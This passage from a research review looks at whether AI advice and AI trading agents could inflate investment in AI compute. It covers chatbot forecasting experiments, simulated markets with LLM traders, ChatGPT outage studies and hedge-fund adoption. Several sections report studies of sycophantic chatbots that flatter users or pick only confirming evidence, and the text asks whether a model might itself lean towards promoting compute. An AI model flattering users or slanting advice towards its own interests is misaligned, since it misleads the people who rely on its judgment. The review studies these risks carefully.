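| Up $5.11 | none | down $7.31 |
| No change | up $5.11 | down $2.20 |
| Down $2.20 | up $7.31 | none |

In the top row, ChatGPT had no effect and colleagues made managers less optimistic. This is plausible, because one of the explanations Çelebi reports is that people in a group moderate extreme views to avoid looking naive. The comparison also can't separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of being alone, since the managers who used it were alone. Managers who spent the same time alone with a search engine might have become just as optimistic.

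The result on accuracy is weaker than the result on optimism because, however many managers took part, there were few actual prices to compare their forecasts with, and only one if they all forecast the same month. Suppose the ChatGPT users expected $140 on average and the discussion groups expected $133. The discussion groups would be more accurate if the price turned out to be $131, but less accurate if it was $142, so one month can't show which kind of advice is better for forecasting.

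Nvidia makes AI chips, and its share price had also risen a great deal. ChatGPT may have extended the trend, favoured AI or been optimistic about shares in general, and a test of one company can't separate these explanations. Researchers could check for a lean towards AI by showing ChatGPT the same chart under different names, such as a chip maker's and an oil company's. If it raised both forecasts equally, favouring AI would not be the cause. The version used here also had no current market data, unlike most chatbots in 2026.

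### Flattery and confidence

If flattery by chatbots, which researchers call sycophancy, simply strengthens what people already think, it should push enthusiasts and sceptics further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann tested the general idea in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including forecasting the stock market and dividing a portfolio. Participants said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The group with no chatbot, which the Nvidia experiment lacked, shows what people decide without consulting anyone.

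The ordinary chatbot flattered people, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the opposite. Even the more sycophantic version did not push people significantly further apart than no chatbot did.

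Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned from the arguments and facts in the answers and discounted the flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. People whose chatbot gave more opposing arguments moved further from their initial leaning. Weekly users of AI converged more than others, which fits the idea that experience teaches people to discount flattery.

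This counts against the prediction that flattery drives enthusiasts and sceptics apart, at least for small decisions that people make alone in a few minutes. It doesn't rule out steering, because two groups can converge while both spend more. Suppose sceptical companies would have built one data hall each on average, and enthusiastic ones three. If advice that favours AI raises those averages to 1.8 and 3.2, the difference narrows from 2 to 1.4, but the average across both groups rises from 2 to 2.5.

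Flattery can still do harm when people don't notice that the evidence is selected. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) works out what happens when an AI picks true examples that fit the user's belief. A person who takes them for a fair sample should update like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the example if the belief is true / chance if the alternative is true)

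Suppose someone is guessing a hidden rule for sets of three numbers and gives "rising even numbers" a 10 per cent chance, when the real rule is "any rising numbers". Only about one set in eight would be all even under the real rule, so each all-even example multiplies the odds of the wrong rule by eight. The person should give the wrong rule a 47 per cent chance after one such example and 88 per cent after two. The examples are true and the reasoning is sound, but the examples were not chosen at random. The paper's experiment used a similar number puzzle, and participants grew strongly committed to beliefs for which they had little evidence. Those who saw randomly chosen sets had to deal with numbers they did not expect.

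A finance chief who believes that data halls always fill up could have the same experience with a chatbot that listed only the successful ones. The two studies are compatible because Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also got opposing arguments, though fewer.

Other work suggests that talking to a chatbot raises users' confidence whether or not it flatters them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a set of user studies from 2026, confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between flattering and objective versions, though participants rated the objective version lower for respect. A manager's increased confidence after using an LLM is therefore poor evidence that the LLM was flattering.

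### Persuasion

Studies of persuasion come closer to the goal-directed case than studies of chatbots that agree with everyone, since those chatbots don't push people in one direction. Conlon and Schwardmann list five studies, from 2021 to 2026, as evidence that people can engineer AI to persuade. The instructions given to a model make a large difference. Conlon and Schwardmann also discuss a 2025 study by Rathje and co-authors on four divisive political issues, in which standard models had no effect on attitudes, but models told to be sycophantic or the opposite sometimes changed them.

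*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Some discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side were less willing to repair the relationship than the others. The flattering chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so the effect did not require an unusually flattering system. But the experiments had no group that used no AI, so the results can't show whether the flattering chatbot made people less willing or the other one made them more willing.

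Only one of the studies that Conlon and Schwardmann review, Sun and Wang (2026), concerns opinions of an AI technology. Participants discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. When the chatbot agreed with them without flattering them, they trusted it more, but their attitudes to the cars hardly changed. People may therefore come to trust an adviser more without thinking better of the technology it describes. That trust could matter if the adviser later gives a slanted forecast.

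In all of this persuasion research, people set the aim, so it can't show whether a model would choose to promote compute.

### From a changed forecast to a changed budget

A manager in the Nvidia experiment risked nothing by raising a forecast by $5, whereas a company that builds a data hall commits money for years. Several things can happen to a slanted forecast before the company decides to build.

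Discussion with colleagues may correct the optimism that AI advice adds. The Nvidia experiment tested AI advice and discussion separately, but companies usually combine them. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend doing so, with the discussion coming after the AI's first assessment. If discussion lowers forecasts as much in a boardroom as it did in the experiment, much of the added optimism could disappear. But it could survive if everyone brings figures from the same model and mistakes their agreement for confirmation. No one has tested the combination on an investment decision.

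A model that overrates AI could still be more accurate than the person it replaces. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) collected sales forecasts from over 6,000 American companies over five years and paid for accuracy. The forecasts were biased and too precise, and their errors were predictable, particularly in smaller companies. Testing for steering requires comparison with a neutral model, which neither that survey nor the Nvidia experiment included.

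The forecast then has to affect what gets built. If the supply of chips and grid connections already limits construction, a company that expects more demand may bid up their prices without adding any capacity. Buying shares affects construction even less directly. Someone who buys Nvidia or Microsoft shares on a chatbot's advice normally pays another investor rather than the company. A higher share price can make it easier for the company to raise money later, but this matters less to a hyperscaler that pays for data centres mainly from its own revenue than to a neocloud.

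Small effects could still add up to large sums. Suppose, using invented percentages, that slanted advice raises demand forecasts by 4 per cent at a quarter of companies, that discussion removes half of the increase, and that construction follows the forecasts exactly. Total spending would then rise by 0.5 per cent. For the four hyperscalers' forecast capex in 2026, that would be about $3.7 billion, which is enough to matter but far too little to notice in the total.

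Audits could get somewhat closer by asking models to divide a budget instead of rating a job. *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to connect a model's internal representation of Bitcoin with its stated preference and its effect on a decision. The same method could test whether a model prefers a data hall to a warehouse with identical expected returns. To learn whether people follow the advice, a company would have to randomly assign its planning teams either an ordinary model or one corrected for its bias, then compare the budgets its board approved. A company that approves only a few data centres a year would need a long time to get a clear answer.

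## Simulated markets with AI traders

Researchers can run a simulated market as often as they like, whereas a company approves only a few data centres a year. They also set the asset's value themselves, so they can measure a bubble directly, which nobody can do for Nvidia shares.

### A share worth exactly 14

The most widely used design goes back to an experiment that Vernon Smith and two co-authors published in 1988. In a recent version, each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Every round, a share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal chances, so the expected dividend is 0.7. Cash earns 5 per cent interest per round. The share is worth the amount of cash that would earn as much as the share pays:

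value = expected dividend / interest rate = 0.7 / 0.05 = 14

The experimenters buy back every share for 14 after the last round, so a share's value never changes. A trader who pays 28 gives up 1.4 in interest each round for an expected dividend of 0.7, and gets only 14 back at the end. Paying 28 therefore makes sense only if the trader expects to resell at a similar or higher price. Human traders know all these numbers, but they reliably bid shares far above their value before the price crashes.

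Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran this market with 20 copies of one model at a time, using six models available in 2024, and compared the results with 19 markets of human traders. The average human price had a mean squared error of about 430, the same as being about 21 away from the true value in every round. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the equivalent distance was less than 1. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded below 14 for a while, and Mistral Large produced a small bubble.

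Grok-2 and the older GPT-3.5 made larger bubbles, and GPT-3.5's price kept rising without a crash. But even GPT-3.5's price was only about 5 away from the true value. When all six models traded together, the price stayed near 14 in two of three markets and formed a modest bubble in the third. On this evidence, handing trades over to AI would make bubbles smaller.

### Following the crowd

Bubbles can also grow through herding, in which traders ignore their own information and follow the market. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports an experiment on four LLMs that had earlier been run on 32 financial professionals. The asset was normally worth 50 but sometimes turned out to be worth 0 or 100, and traders received private signals that were right 70 per cent of the time. The models bought on good signals and sold on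 bad ones in 97 per cent of their decisions, compared with 51 per cent for the professionals. The professionals made the same trade whatever their signal in 12 per cent of decisions, and the models never did.

This independence sometimes cost the models money. In one round the price was 62, after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 70 if its signal was good and 30 if bad, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. But given the information in the earlier trades, the asset was worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so buying was right either way. When Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models to maximise profit, the models made the same trade whatever their signal in 59 per cent of decisions. A bank would probably give its trading agents similar guidance.

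The models also made fewer rational decisions when the researchers used red for good news and green for bad. The share fell from 99 to 51 per cent, and in a quarter of cases the models traded in the wrong direction. Associations from training can apparently override clear instructions, which makes it more plausible that the word "AI" could affect a trade too.

Other research on herding is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, describes a study in which models copied analysts' ratings and a simulation of up to 1,000 investors in which optimism spread and became self-fulfilling. None of the studies it reviewed measured herding among AI agents in live trading. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) says that experiments have not yet tested whether agents influence one another more strongly when markets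 are under stress.

### Bubbles that prompts can enlarge or shrink

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested fourteen models on the same share worth 14, and the results were much less reassuring. On average across all its markets, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, as it does with human traders. The table shows the price's typical distance from 14 (root mean squared error) for the traders in the earlier study and some of those in the new one.

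| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20.7 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | not tested | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | not tested | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | not tested | 7.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | not tested |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | not tested | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 0.2 |
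| DeepSeek V3 | not tested | less than 0.1 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse in the second study, although Ouyang and Sui told them in the instructions that the share was worth exactly 14. The second study had 20 rounds instead of 30, and its prompts may have differed in other ways. If such details can change the result this much, neither study is a good guide to how the same models would trade real shares.

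The agents showed two familiar human biases. They extrapolated from recent price changes, raising their forecast return over the next ten rounds by about 4 to 6 percentage points after a 10 per cent price rise in the latest round. They also showed the disposition effect, being about 2 to 5 percentage points more likely to sell when the price was above the average they had paid. In notes written before trading, agents more often planned to ride the bubble and sell to later buyers when the price was above 14, so ignorance of the share's value was not the main problem.

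Ouyang and Sui then gave every agent in a market an extra instruction that encouraged or discouraged one way of thinking. The average price without an extra instruction was 17.0. Encouraging agents to believe in a "new era" raised it to 22.5, and encouraging them to chase price trends raised it to 22.3. Discouraging extrapolation lowered it to 14.7, and telling agents to worry more about losses lowered it to 14.1. Many of the other instructions made no clear difference.

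"New era" thinking is common in technology booms, so the first of these results is relevant to AI investment. A company that added a similar instruction to a popular trading agent could raise prices without changing the model. But every trader in the experiment received the instruction, whereas a real agent would trade against people and models that had not received it.

### When forecasts move prices

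Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a different market, in which six participants forecast the price and their forecasts help to determine it. The price in period *t* is:

*p*ₜ = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects interest of 5 per cent, so the asset is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63 / 1.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. High forecasts therefore produce a price almost as high. Participants know the dividend and the interest rate but not the equation, and they earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods in a row.

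The study tested fifteen models in 50-period markets where all six participants were copies of the same model. Five models formed bubbles. Seven others formed none, but most of their agents made biased forecasts. Only GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or very near 60. The table compares the five that formed bubbles with the people in the original experiment.

| Participants | Markets with a bubble | Average periods to reach the peak | Average periods for the price to halve |
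|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5 of 6 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 17 of 17 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 12.7 | 12.3 |

Moderately capable models seem most prone to bubbles. To form a bubble, a model has to spot an accelerating trend and extend it. Qwen3-14B, for example, formed no bubbles when the researchers turned its reasoning off. But a stronger model works out that the asset is worth 60, which might suggest that bubbles will disappear as models improve.

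Results from mixed markets contradict that hope. Saxena and colleagues combined six different models, only two of which had formed bubbles on their own, and ran the same market 50 times. A bubble formed in about half the runs, sometimes after 25 calm periods. Bubbles could form because the stronger models changed their behaviour. When Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini joined five copies of Qwen3-14B, each began by forecasting 60, earned little because the price was far higher, and switched to following the trend. Switching was sensible given the incentives, since a forecast of 60 is wrong when everyone else's forecasts have pushed the price to 300.

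GPT-5 Mini adapted by trading cautiously, which made the bubbles slower. Gemini 3 Flash adapted by trying to predict what the others would forecast, which earned it more but made the bubbles rise and fall faster. It also sometimes referred to the price equation, which nobody had given it, so its training data probably included the original experiment. None of the models reproduced the human results from memory, but Gemini may have had an advantage that it would lack in an unfamiliar market. The unpredictable results also come from only one combination of six models, and all the markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B formed bubbles.

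### Many traders, few models

Traders can move together without copying one another if they use the same model, or different models that reason alike. Researchers call this reliance on a few similar models monoculture. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between price and value, and checked whether the rest was similar across models. If the average correlation between models is *ρ* and the variance for one model is *σ*², the variance of the average of *N* models is:

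variance = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

Only the first part shrinks as more models join. With the values Ross and colleagues estimated, one model has a variance of 0.021, ten together have about 0.011, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.010. If the models were independent, ten would have a variance of only 0.002.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Buying models from several companies may therefore add less variety than one would expect. This finding rests on only seven models, and the 21 pairs they form are not independent, because each model appears in six of them.

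Similar behaviour improved prices when the traders had good information. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 model. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the AI traders received a roughly accurate estimate of it. The price followed the value more closely as the number of AI traders increased. With only AI traders, the price differed from the value by an average of 1.3 to 2.1.

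Shared false information reversed this benefit. Every round, the researchers showed all the AI traders eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling them to trade on a lower figure. The average pricing error in markets with only AI traders was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the comments were neutral.

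UUNet's claim about internet traffic similarly reached investors through several apparently independent sources. If many AI traders read the same inflated forecast of compute demand, adding more of them could make chip share prices less accurate. But Ross and colleagues tested only false pessimism, in a market where nobody checked the comments against other evidence.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, used equations instead of actual LLMs to simulate AI agents that manage money for a very large number of clients. The formula gives the number of independent investors to which all these clients are equivalent:

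effective number = 1 / [(1 − *h*) × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *H*)]

Here *h* is the share of the variation in views that is personal to each client, *r* is the share of the models' variation that is common to all models, and *H* measures how concentrated the market for models is. Kohli assumes an *h* of 0.4, takes an *r* of 0.48 from Ross and colleagues, and calculates an *H* of 0.66 from chatbot use. These values give a result of about 2.0. With an unlimited number of equally popular models, *H* would be close to zero and the result would rise only to 3.5.

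In Kohli's simulation, this similarity made clients crowd into the same shares but did not worsen market-wide sell-offs, which came mainly from automatic rules that cut holdings after losses or when prices became volatile. The clients' shared views mostly led them to move money from one share to another. If the same holds in real markets, AI monoculture might raise chip makers' share prices relative to those of other companies without much effect on the market as a whole.

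Concentration did matter when one provider's model went wrong. A false pessimistic view lowered the market by up to 1.05 per cent when it affected a provider with 80 per cent of clients, and by 0.19 per cent when it affected one of ten equal providers. But the shared views in this simulation shifted at random, so it could not show the effect of a lasting preference for AI companies.

### What might set AI-driven prices apart

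AI traders might follow less varied strategies than people do. Henning and colleagues reported that final portfolio values differed less among AI traders than among people. This is weak evidence, because trading at a fair price brings no gain or loss on average, so portfolio values stay similar whenever the price is near the fair value of 14. Similar portfolio values after a large bubble would be stronger evidence. Ouyang and Sui's Llama 3.1 market came close to this, with a variance in portfolio values of 31, compared with 278 in the GPT-4o Mini market, where the bubble was about as big. Ross and colleagues measured correlations that are better evidence of similar behaviour, but they did not compare the models with people.

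Traders who think alike also have little reason to trade with one another. Ouyang and Sui found that agents traded more shares when their forecasts differed more, so a bubble driven by one model might grow with unusually little trading. But on average across their markets, trading was heaviest around the price peak, as in many human bubbles.

AI traders might also act on their beliefs more quickly. Agents were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to be net buyers when their forecast return for the current round was 10 points higher. Ouyang and Sui contrast this with a survey of real investors, whose expectations had only a weak effect on their portfolios. But the agents had to give a forecast every round along with any orders, while real investors may be busy or want to avoid trading costs, so people in the same laboratory market might act just as promptly.

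*Machine Spirits* offers a fairer comparison, since people and models traded in the same kind of market. All five models that formed bubbles reached the peak faster than people did, four of them in about half the time. Prices then fell more slowly than in human markets for every model except o3. A fast rise followed by a slow fall could therefore be a sign of AI traders, but the pattern depends on the model.

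The most distinctive sign of AI influence would be a sudden change in prices when a new model replaces an old one, because human traders do not all change their habits on the same day. Versions of a model can differ greatly. Llama 3.1 produced the biggest bubble in Ouyang and Sui's study, while its successor, Llama 3.3, priced the share almost perfectly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differed nearly as much.

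None of these studies replaced a model while a market was running, so they show only that such a break is possible. Researchers could test it by letting Llama 3.1 inflate the price for ten rounds and then giving its portfolios to Llama 3.3. In real markets, the break would be less sharp because users would switch models at different times and trade alongside other models and people trading without one. New standing instructions could also change prices, even if the model stayed the same.

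The experiments reasonably support the idea that AI traders behave alike and partly support the idea that they act faster, but they have not tested for breaks when models are replaced. Even clear signs of this kind would show only that AI systems were trading, since a market full of AI traders could still price compute correctly.

### What the simulations leave out

The number of shares in these markets never changes, and nobody builds anything when the price rises. In the compute buildout, high share prices can help companies raise money for new data centres. The added capacity can lower the rent that chips earn, and therefore the value of the companies that own them. A simulation of the buildout would need to include this feedback between share prices and construction.

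These markets also have no lenders, although researchers have simulated lenders separately. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had eight AI creditors decide whether to extend a loan or demand repayment from a borrower that could pay everyone if they waited. The borrower defaulted in 83 per cent of the runs, because early repayments forced it to sell assets at a discount. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the loan could succeed or fail, and they had no human creditors for comparison. Still, if lenders to neoclouds relied on similar agents, AI might end a construction boom early rather than prolong it.

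The traders also decide alone and immediately, whereas a data centre needs approval from a board, and often from a bank and an electricity company. These delays could stop a brief burst of optimism in share prices from affecting construction, but a bias that lasted for years would have time to affect it.

Above all, the assets in these experiments have nothing to do with AI. A share that pays 0.7 a round gives a model no reason to apply a pro-AI bias, and an agent that wanted more compute would not get any by bidding up the share's price. Researchers could test for such a bias here too by changing the company's description from a biscuit maker in one run to a data-centre builder in the next. Simulating an asset whose value depends on AI would be harder. Building data centres could improve AI, which could in turn make data centres more valuable, so researchers would have no fixed value against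 which to measure a bubble.

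## How far investors and companies already rely on AI

Nobody keeps a public record of which people in real markets consult a chatbot, so researchers can't track AI use there as exactly as they can in a simulated market, where they know which traders are AI systems. They rely instead on indirect evidence, such as how trading changes when ChatGPT fails or how much published text reads as if a model wrote it.

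### When ChatGPT stops working

A natural experiment is an outside event that changes one factor as if by lot, and a ChatGPT outage comes close to being one. When a software bug or a power failure takes the service down, everyone who relies on it loses it at the same moment, whatever the market is doing. Researchers can compare trading in those minutes with trading in the same shares when ChatGPT was working:

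effect of losing ChatGPT = trading during the outage − usual trading at that time of day

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that trading volume in American shares dropped during eight major ChatGPT outages that fell within trading hours between February and August 2023. Two articles from the researchers' university disagree about the size of the drop. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts it at about 10 per cent of average volume, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at about 6 per cent. Even the lower figure is large, given that ChatGPT was less than a year old.

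According to Chong, trading did not fall until about 30 minutes after a ChatGPT outage began. Trading would have fallen at once if ChatGPT had been placing orders, so investors were probably using it for research. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news and for companies with many short-term institutional owners, which suggests that professionals were using ChatGPT too.

Cheng and colleagues also concluded that ChatGPT made share prices more informative in the long run, meaning that prices better reflected companies' fundamentals. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) used the change in each company's trading during outages to estimate how heavily investors relied on ChatGPT for that company, then tested whether heavier use went with more informative prices. This result is less secure than the one on trading volume because heavy ChatGPT use,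 unlike outages, does not occur as if at random. Prices could also become more accurate on average while remaining too high for one group of companies, such as those that build data centres.

### Do chatbots make investors think alike?

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, reached a more worrying conclusion from 21 outages in 2023 and 2024. The study looked mainly at private investors, whose trades researchers can often recognise because brokers fill them off the exchange at a fraction of a cent better than the quoted price. For example, the outage of 20 March 2023 began at 12:41 New York time and lasted past the market's close at 16:00, or 40 five-minute intervals. The study compared these with the same intervals on the previous five trading days, leaving out 15 March because ChatGPT had failed that day too.

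| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Volume of private investors' trades | −5.6% |
| Number of private investors' trades | −6.3% |
| How far a trade moves the price | −15% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

Investors also seem to have disagreed more about individual shares during ChatGPT outages, and shares moved together less. Within an industry, the largest common movement explained 14.1 per cent of the variation in five-minute returns during outages, compared with 20.8 per cent at other times. He's interpretation is that ChatGPT gives many people similar views at the same time, so their mistakes add up instead of cancelling out.

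The results on trading volume are fairly convincing. They held after days with company news or major economic announcements were excluded, and a check on the day before each outage found no significant change. The figure for market-wide volatility is much less reliable. The study has 1.56 million observations, but market-wide volatility is the same for every share at any given time, so the comparison is between 21 outages and at most 105 earlier periods. A few unusually calm afternoons could change the result considerably. It would also be surprising if a 5.6 per cent drop in trading by one group of investors removed more than a quarter of the market's common volatility. The measures of disagreement are also indirect, because they rely on unusually heavy trading, which can have other causes.

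This study doesn't suggest that ChatGPT makes investors buy too much, even if it makes them think alike. Their orders were not significantly more one-sided when ChatGPT was available. When private investors sold heavily, the share price tended to fall for about 15 minutes and then recover within three to five days, so they had overreacted and pushed it too low. Purchases showed no such reversal. The reversal after heavy selling weakened during ChatGPT outages, though in the simplest version of the test the difference was only weakly significant. The overreaction also seemed smaller for companies with many recent news events, a group that surely includes Nvidia and the hyperscalers.

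Cheng and colleagues had also found that prices became less volatile during outages and that individual trades moved them less, but they attributed this to a loss of informed trading. On their account, prices move less because fewer people are acting on new information. Neither study had access to ChatGPT's answers, so both explanations remain possible.

Timing might partly explain why the two studies differ. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which the first users of LLMs bring new information into the market, while later users mostly add errors they share with everyone else. In its data, which also rely on outages, prices became more efficient for about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch, until roughly mid-October 2023, and the gains then shrank. All eight outages in the more favourable study came before then. But so did at least nine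 of the 21 in the less favourable one, so timing is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

He acknowledges that the study covers only ChatGPT, and that investors who switched to another chatbot during an outage would make the effect look smaller than it is. He also notes that it has no record of questions, answers or individual accounts, and covers only shares that private investors trade actively. Runjing Lu and two co-authors have since designed a study that deals with switching. LeCompte (2026) explains in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* that their study covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini up to November 2025 and separates outages at one provider from simultaneous outages at several.

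Outages have a more basic limitation as evidence about AI steering, because they remove everything ChatGPT offers, including accurate summaries as well as any lean towards AI. The effect of steering is the difference between using a chatbot that leans towards AI and using a neutral one. Outages are also short. One that lasts an afternoon can delay a trade, but it will hardly affect the decision to build a data centre, which takes months to approve.

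### A month without ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI blocked Italian users from 31 March to 28 April 2023 after Italy's data protection authority accused it of breaking privacy law. The block gave researchers a much longer interruption to study, and it was unexpected and unrelated to the stock market.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares financial analysts in Italy during the country's ChatGPT ban with foreign analysts who covered the same companies and could still use it. Software that detects AI-written text found less of it in the Italian analysts' work. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked most like AI-assisted work. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares also widened, a common sign that traders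 are less sure what a share is worth.

An earlier draft, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), looked at share prices. It rated companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or speed up. Shares in Italian companies with high ratings did about 9 per cent worse during the ban than the comparison suggested they would have without it. The simplest explanation is that investors expected these companies to lose a useful tool. The result is not strong evidence that ChatGPT had been supporting the shares of companies connected with AI, because foreign investors could still consult it about Italian shares. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change.

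Some people also got around the ban. The draft cites a study of programmers whose output recovered within days, while searches rose for software that hides a user's location. Analysts at large companies with strict network rules probably found the ban harder to avoid.

Another study of the ban, by Even-Tov and co-authors, fits poorly with the idea that chatbots make investors more alike. According to He's summary, the ban made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile without changing their risk-adjusted returns, so ChatGPT may have been helping people spread their risks. Both findings could still be true, because each investor could hold a more varied portfolio that was much the same as everyone else's.

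### What private investors ask

Survey estimates of how many private investors use AI depend on what counts as use. In a survey by the trading platform eToro, nearly one in five said they used AI tools to make or adjust portfolio decisions (Katanich, 2025). Earlier surveys cited by He found that over 40 per cent used AI to inform their decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot what a price-earnings ratio is would belong in the second group but not the first. eToro, which also ran one of the earlier surveys, earns money when people trade and may like to present AI as a normal part of investing.

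Records of what people typed are better evidence. Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 1.7 million questions about shares that users asked one of China's largest AI platforms in the first half of 2024. Most users relied on it lightly. CUHK Business School's summary of the study, *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*, reports that 40 per cent asked only one question about shares and 8.5 per cent asked more than 20. People usually began with simple questions, such as which shares to buy, and frequent users moved on to financial statements and competitors.

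Questions to the chatbot increased around company announcements, but mainly when the news media covered them. So people typically heard about a company elsewhere and then asked the chatbot about it. In terms of the Bass model, the idea often came from a newspaper or a friend, and the chatbot influenced what people did with it.

Shares tended to do unusually well on days when the chatbot gave more positive answers about them, particularly when users had rated the answers highly. One of the researchers, Wu Fan, thinks the model "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment" and has no independent influence. This is plausible, but a same-day correlation cannot show whether the positive answers or the share's gains came first. Wu also accepts that users who trust an answer may together push the price up by acting on it.

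Ecker and colleagues found that users' later questions became more like the chatbot's earlier answers, with more specific wording and more financial terms, so the chatbot was affecting at least how people talked about shares. But in a 2025 version of the paper, they report that most of the variation in answers came from differences between users. If people who ask different questions get quite different answers, one popular chatbot won't necessarily push everyone in the same direction.

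The danger is greater when people let the model choose their investments. ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes a working paper in which a version of ChatGPT managed a portfolio of about 20 investments, mostly large technology companies. It kept 18 to 20 per cent of the portfolio in Nvidia, and the portfolio became more concentrated over time. Managers who consulted ChatGPT also became more optimistic in their forecasts of Nvidia's share price. Private investors who copied such a portfolio would raise the share prices of companies involved in the buildout, although most of their money would go to the shareholders who sold to them.

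### Fund managers and analysts

Professional investors handle far more money than most private ones, but they rarely reveal their methods. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, found a way to estimate hedge funds' use of AI from their published holdings. They had ChatGPT assess companies from transcripts of earnings calls. Then they tested how much better they could explain a fund's trades by adding these assessments to ordinary financial figures:

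reliance on AI = *R*²(financial figures and ChatGPT's assessments) − *R*²(financial figures alone)

*R*² is the share of the variation in a fund's trades that the data explain. If financial figures explain 20 per cent and adding ChatGPT's assessments raises this to 26 per cent, the fund's reliance on ChatGPT is 6 percentage points.

By this measure, 21 per cent of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022, over 40 per cent in 2023 and nearly 60 per cent in 2024. These figures allow for the roughly 2 per cent of funds that the method wrongly identifies as users. The 2022 figure still looks high, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November, although software developers could use its underlying model from March. Some funds counted as users may have drawn the same conclusions from earnings calls as ChatGPT did without using it. Sheng and colleagues also surveyed fund managers and found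 a similar rise. Most of the funds that had adopted AI used it to process financial text.

Hedge funds that relied more on AI earned 2 to 4 percentage points more a year, after adjusting for risk. Trades that agreed with ChatGPT's assessment returned 2.57 per cent per quarter, compared with 0.35 per cent for trades that disagreed. This suggests the funds were getting useful information from AI. But favouring AI companies would also have raised returns in 2023 and 2024, because many of their shares soared, and the adjustment for risk may not have removed all of that gain.

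Analysts at banks and brokers seem more hesitant. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) cites a survey by Christ and co-authors in which 58 per cent of professional analysts were reluctant to use generative AI in their research. Only 9 per cent said it made their forecasts more accurate, and 55 per cent were concerned about accuracy or bias.

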